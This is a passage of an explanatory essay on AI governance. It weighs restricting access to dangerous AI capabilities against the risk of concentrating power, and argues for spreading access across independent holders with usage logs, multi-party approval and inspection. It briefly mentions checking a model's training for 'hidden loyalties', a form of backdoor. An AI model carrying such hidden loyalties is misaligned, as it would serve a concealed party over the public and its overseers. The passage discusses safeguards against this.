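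In the months before a new AI capability becomes widely available, only a few companies have it. A longer delay gives defenders more time to prepare for criminals and terrorists, but it also gives those companies, or a government that controls them, more time to use that advantage.

### Restricting access without creating a monopoly

Restricting access to an AI ability is most likely to reduce overall danger when one misuse could be catastrophic and defenses take a long time to build. It is more likely to replace one danger with another when the ability also helps people gain political power, for example by planning a campaign, persuading voters or breaking into an opponent's computers. The people who keep access may then be the ones the public most needs protection from.

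Access to a model can be restricted without leaving one company or agency in sole control. A developer could withhold a model that can break into most computer systems from the public, but let competing security companies, universities, the courts' technical staff and an agency that answers to the legislature use it under supervision. Giving fifty such organizations access would create much less risk of misuse than a public release, and a coup plotter could no longer count on being the only one with the model.

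The holders' independence matters more than their number. If all fifty used the model on the developer's servers, the developer could cut them off together. If all fifty were in one country, its government could do the same, much as the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Keeping copies in several countries would help, but each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

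The people who control the restricted model need limits too. A company could record every use of the model, including by its chief executive, in logs that no one person can delete. It could require approval from several people before anyone removes the model's safeguards, and let outside inspectors check the model's training for hidden loyalties. A government could follow similar rules and buy AI for its army and ministries from several suppliers.

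Developers can also publish a great deal without releasing a dangerous model. Bostrom favors openness about safety techniques, goals and how a company governs itself. He is less certain about companies disclosing what their AI can do, because this would help the public prepare but could also intensify the race or show a government when to take over a project.

A restriction should also have an end date. If open models match the restricted one after four to eight months, keeping defenders from using it for a year would mostly hold back people who obey the rules.
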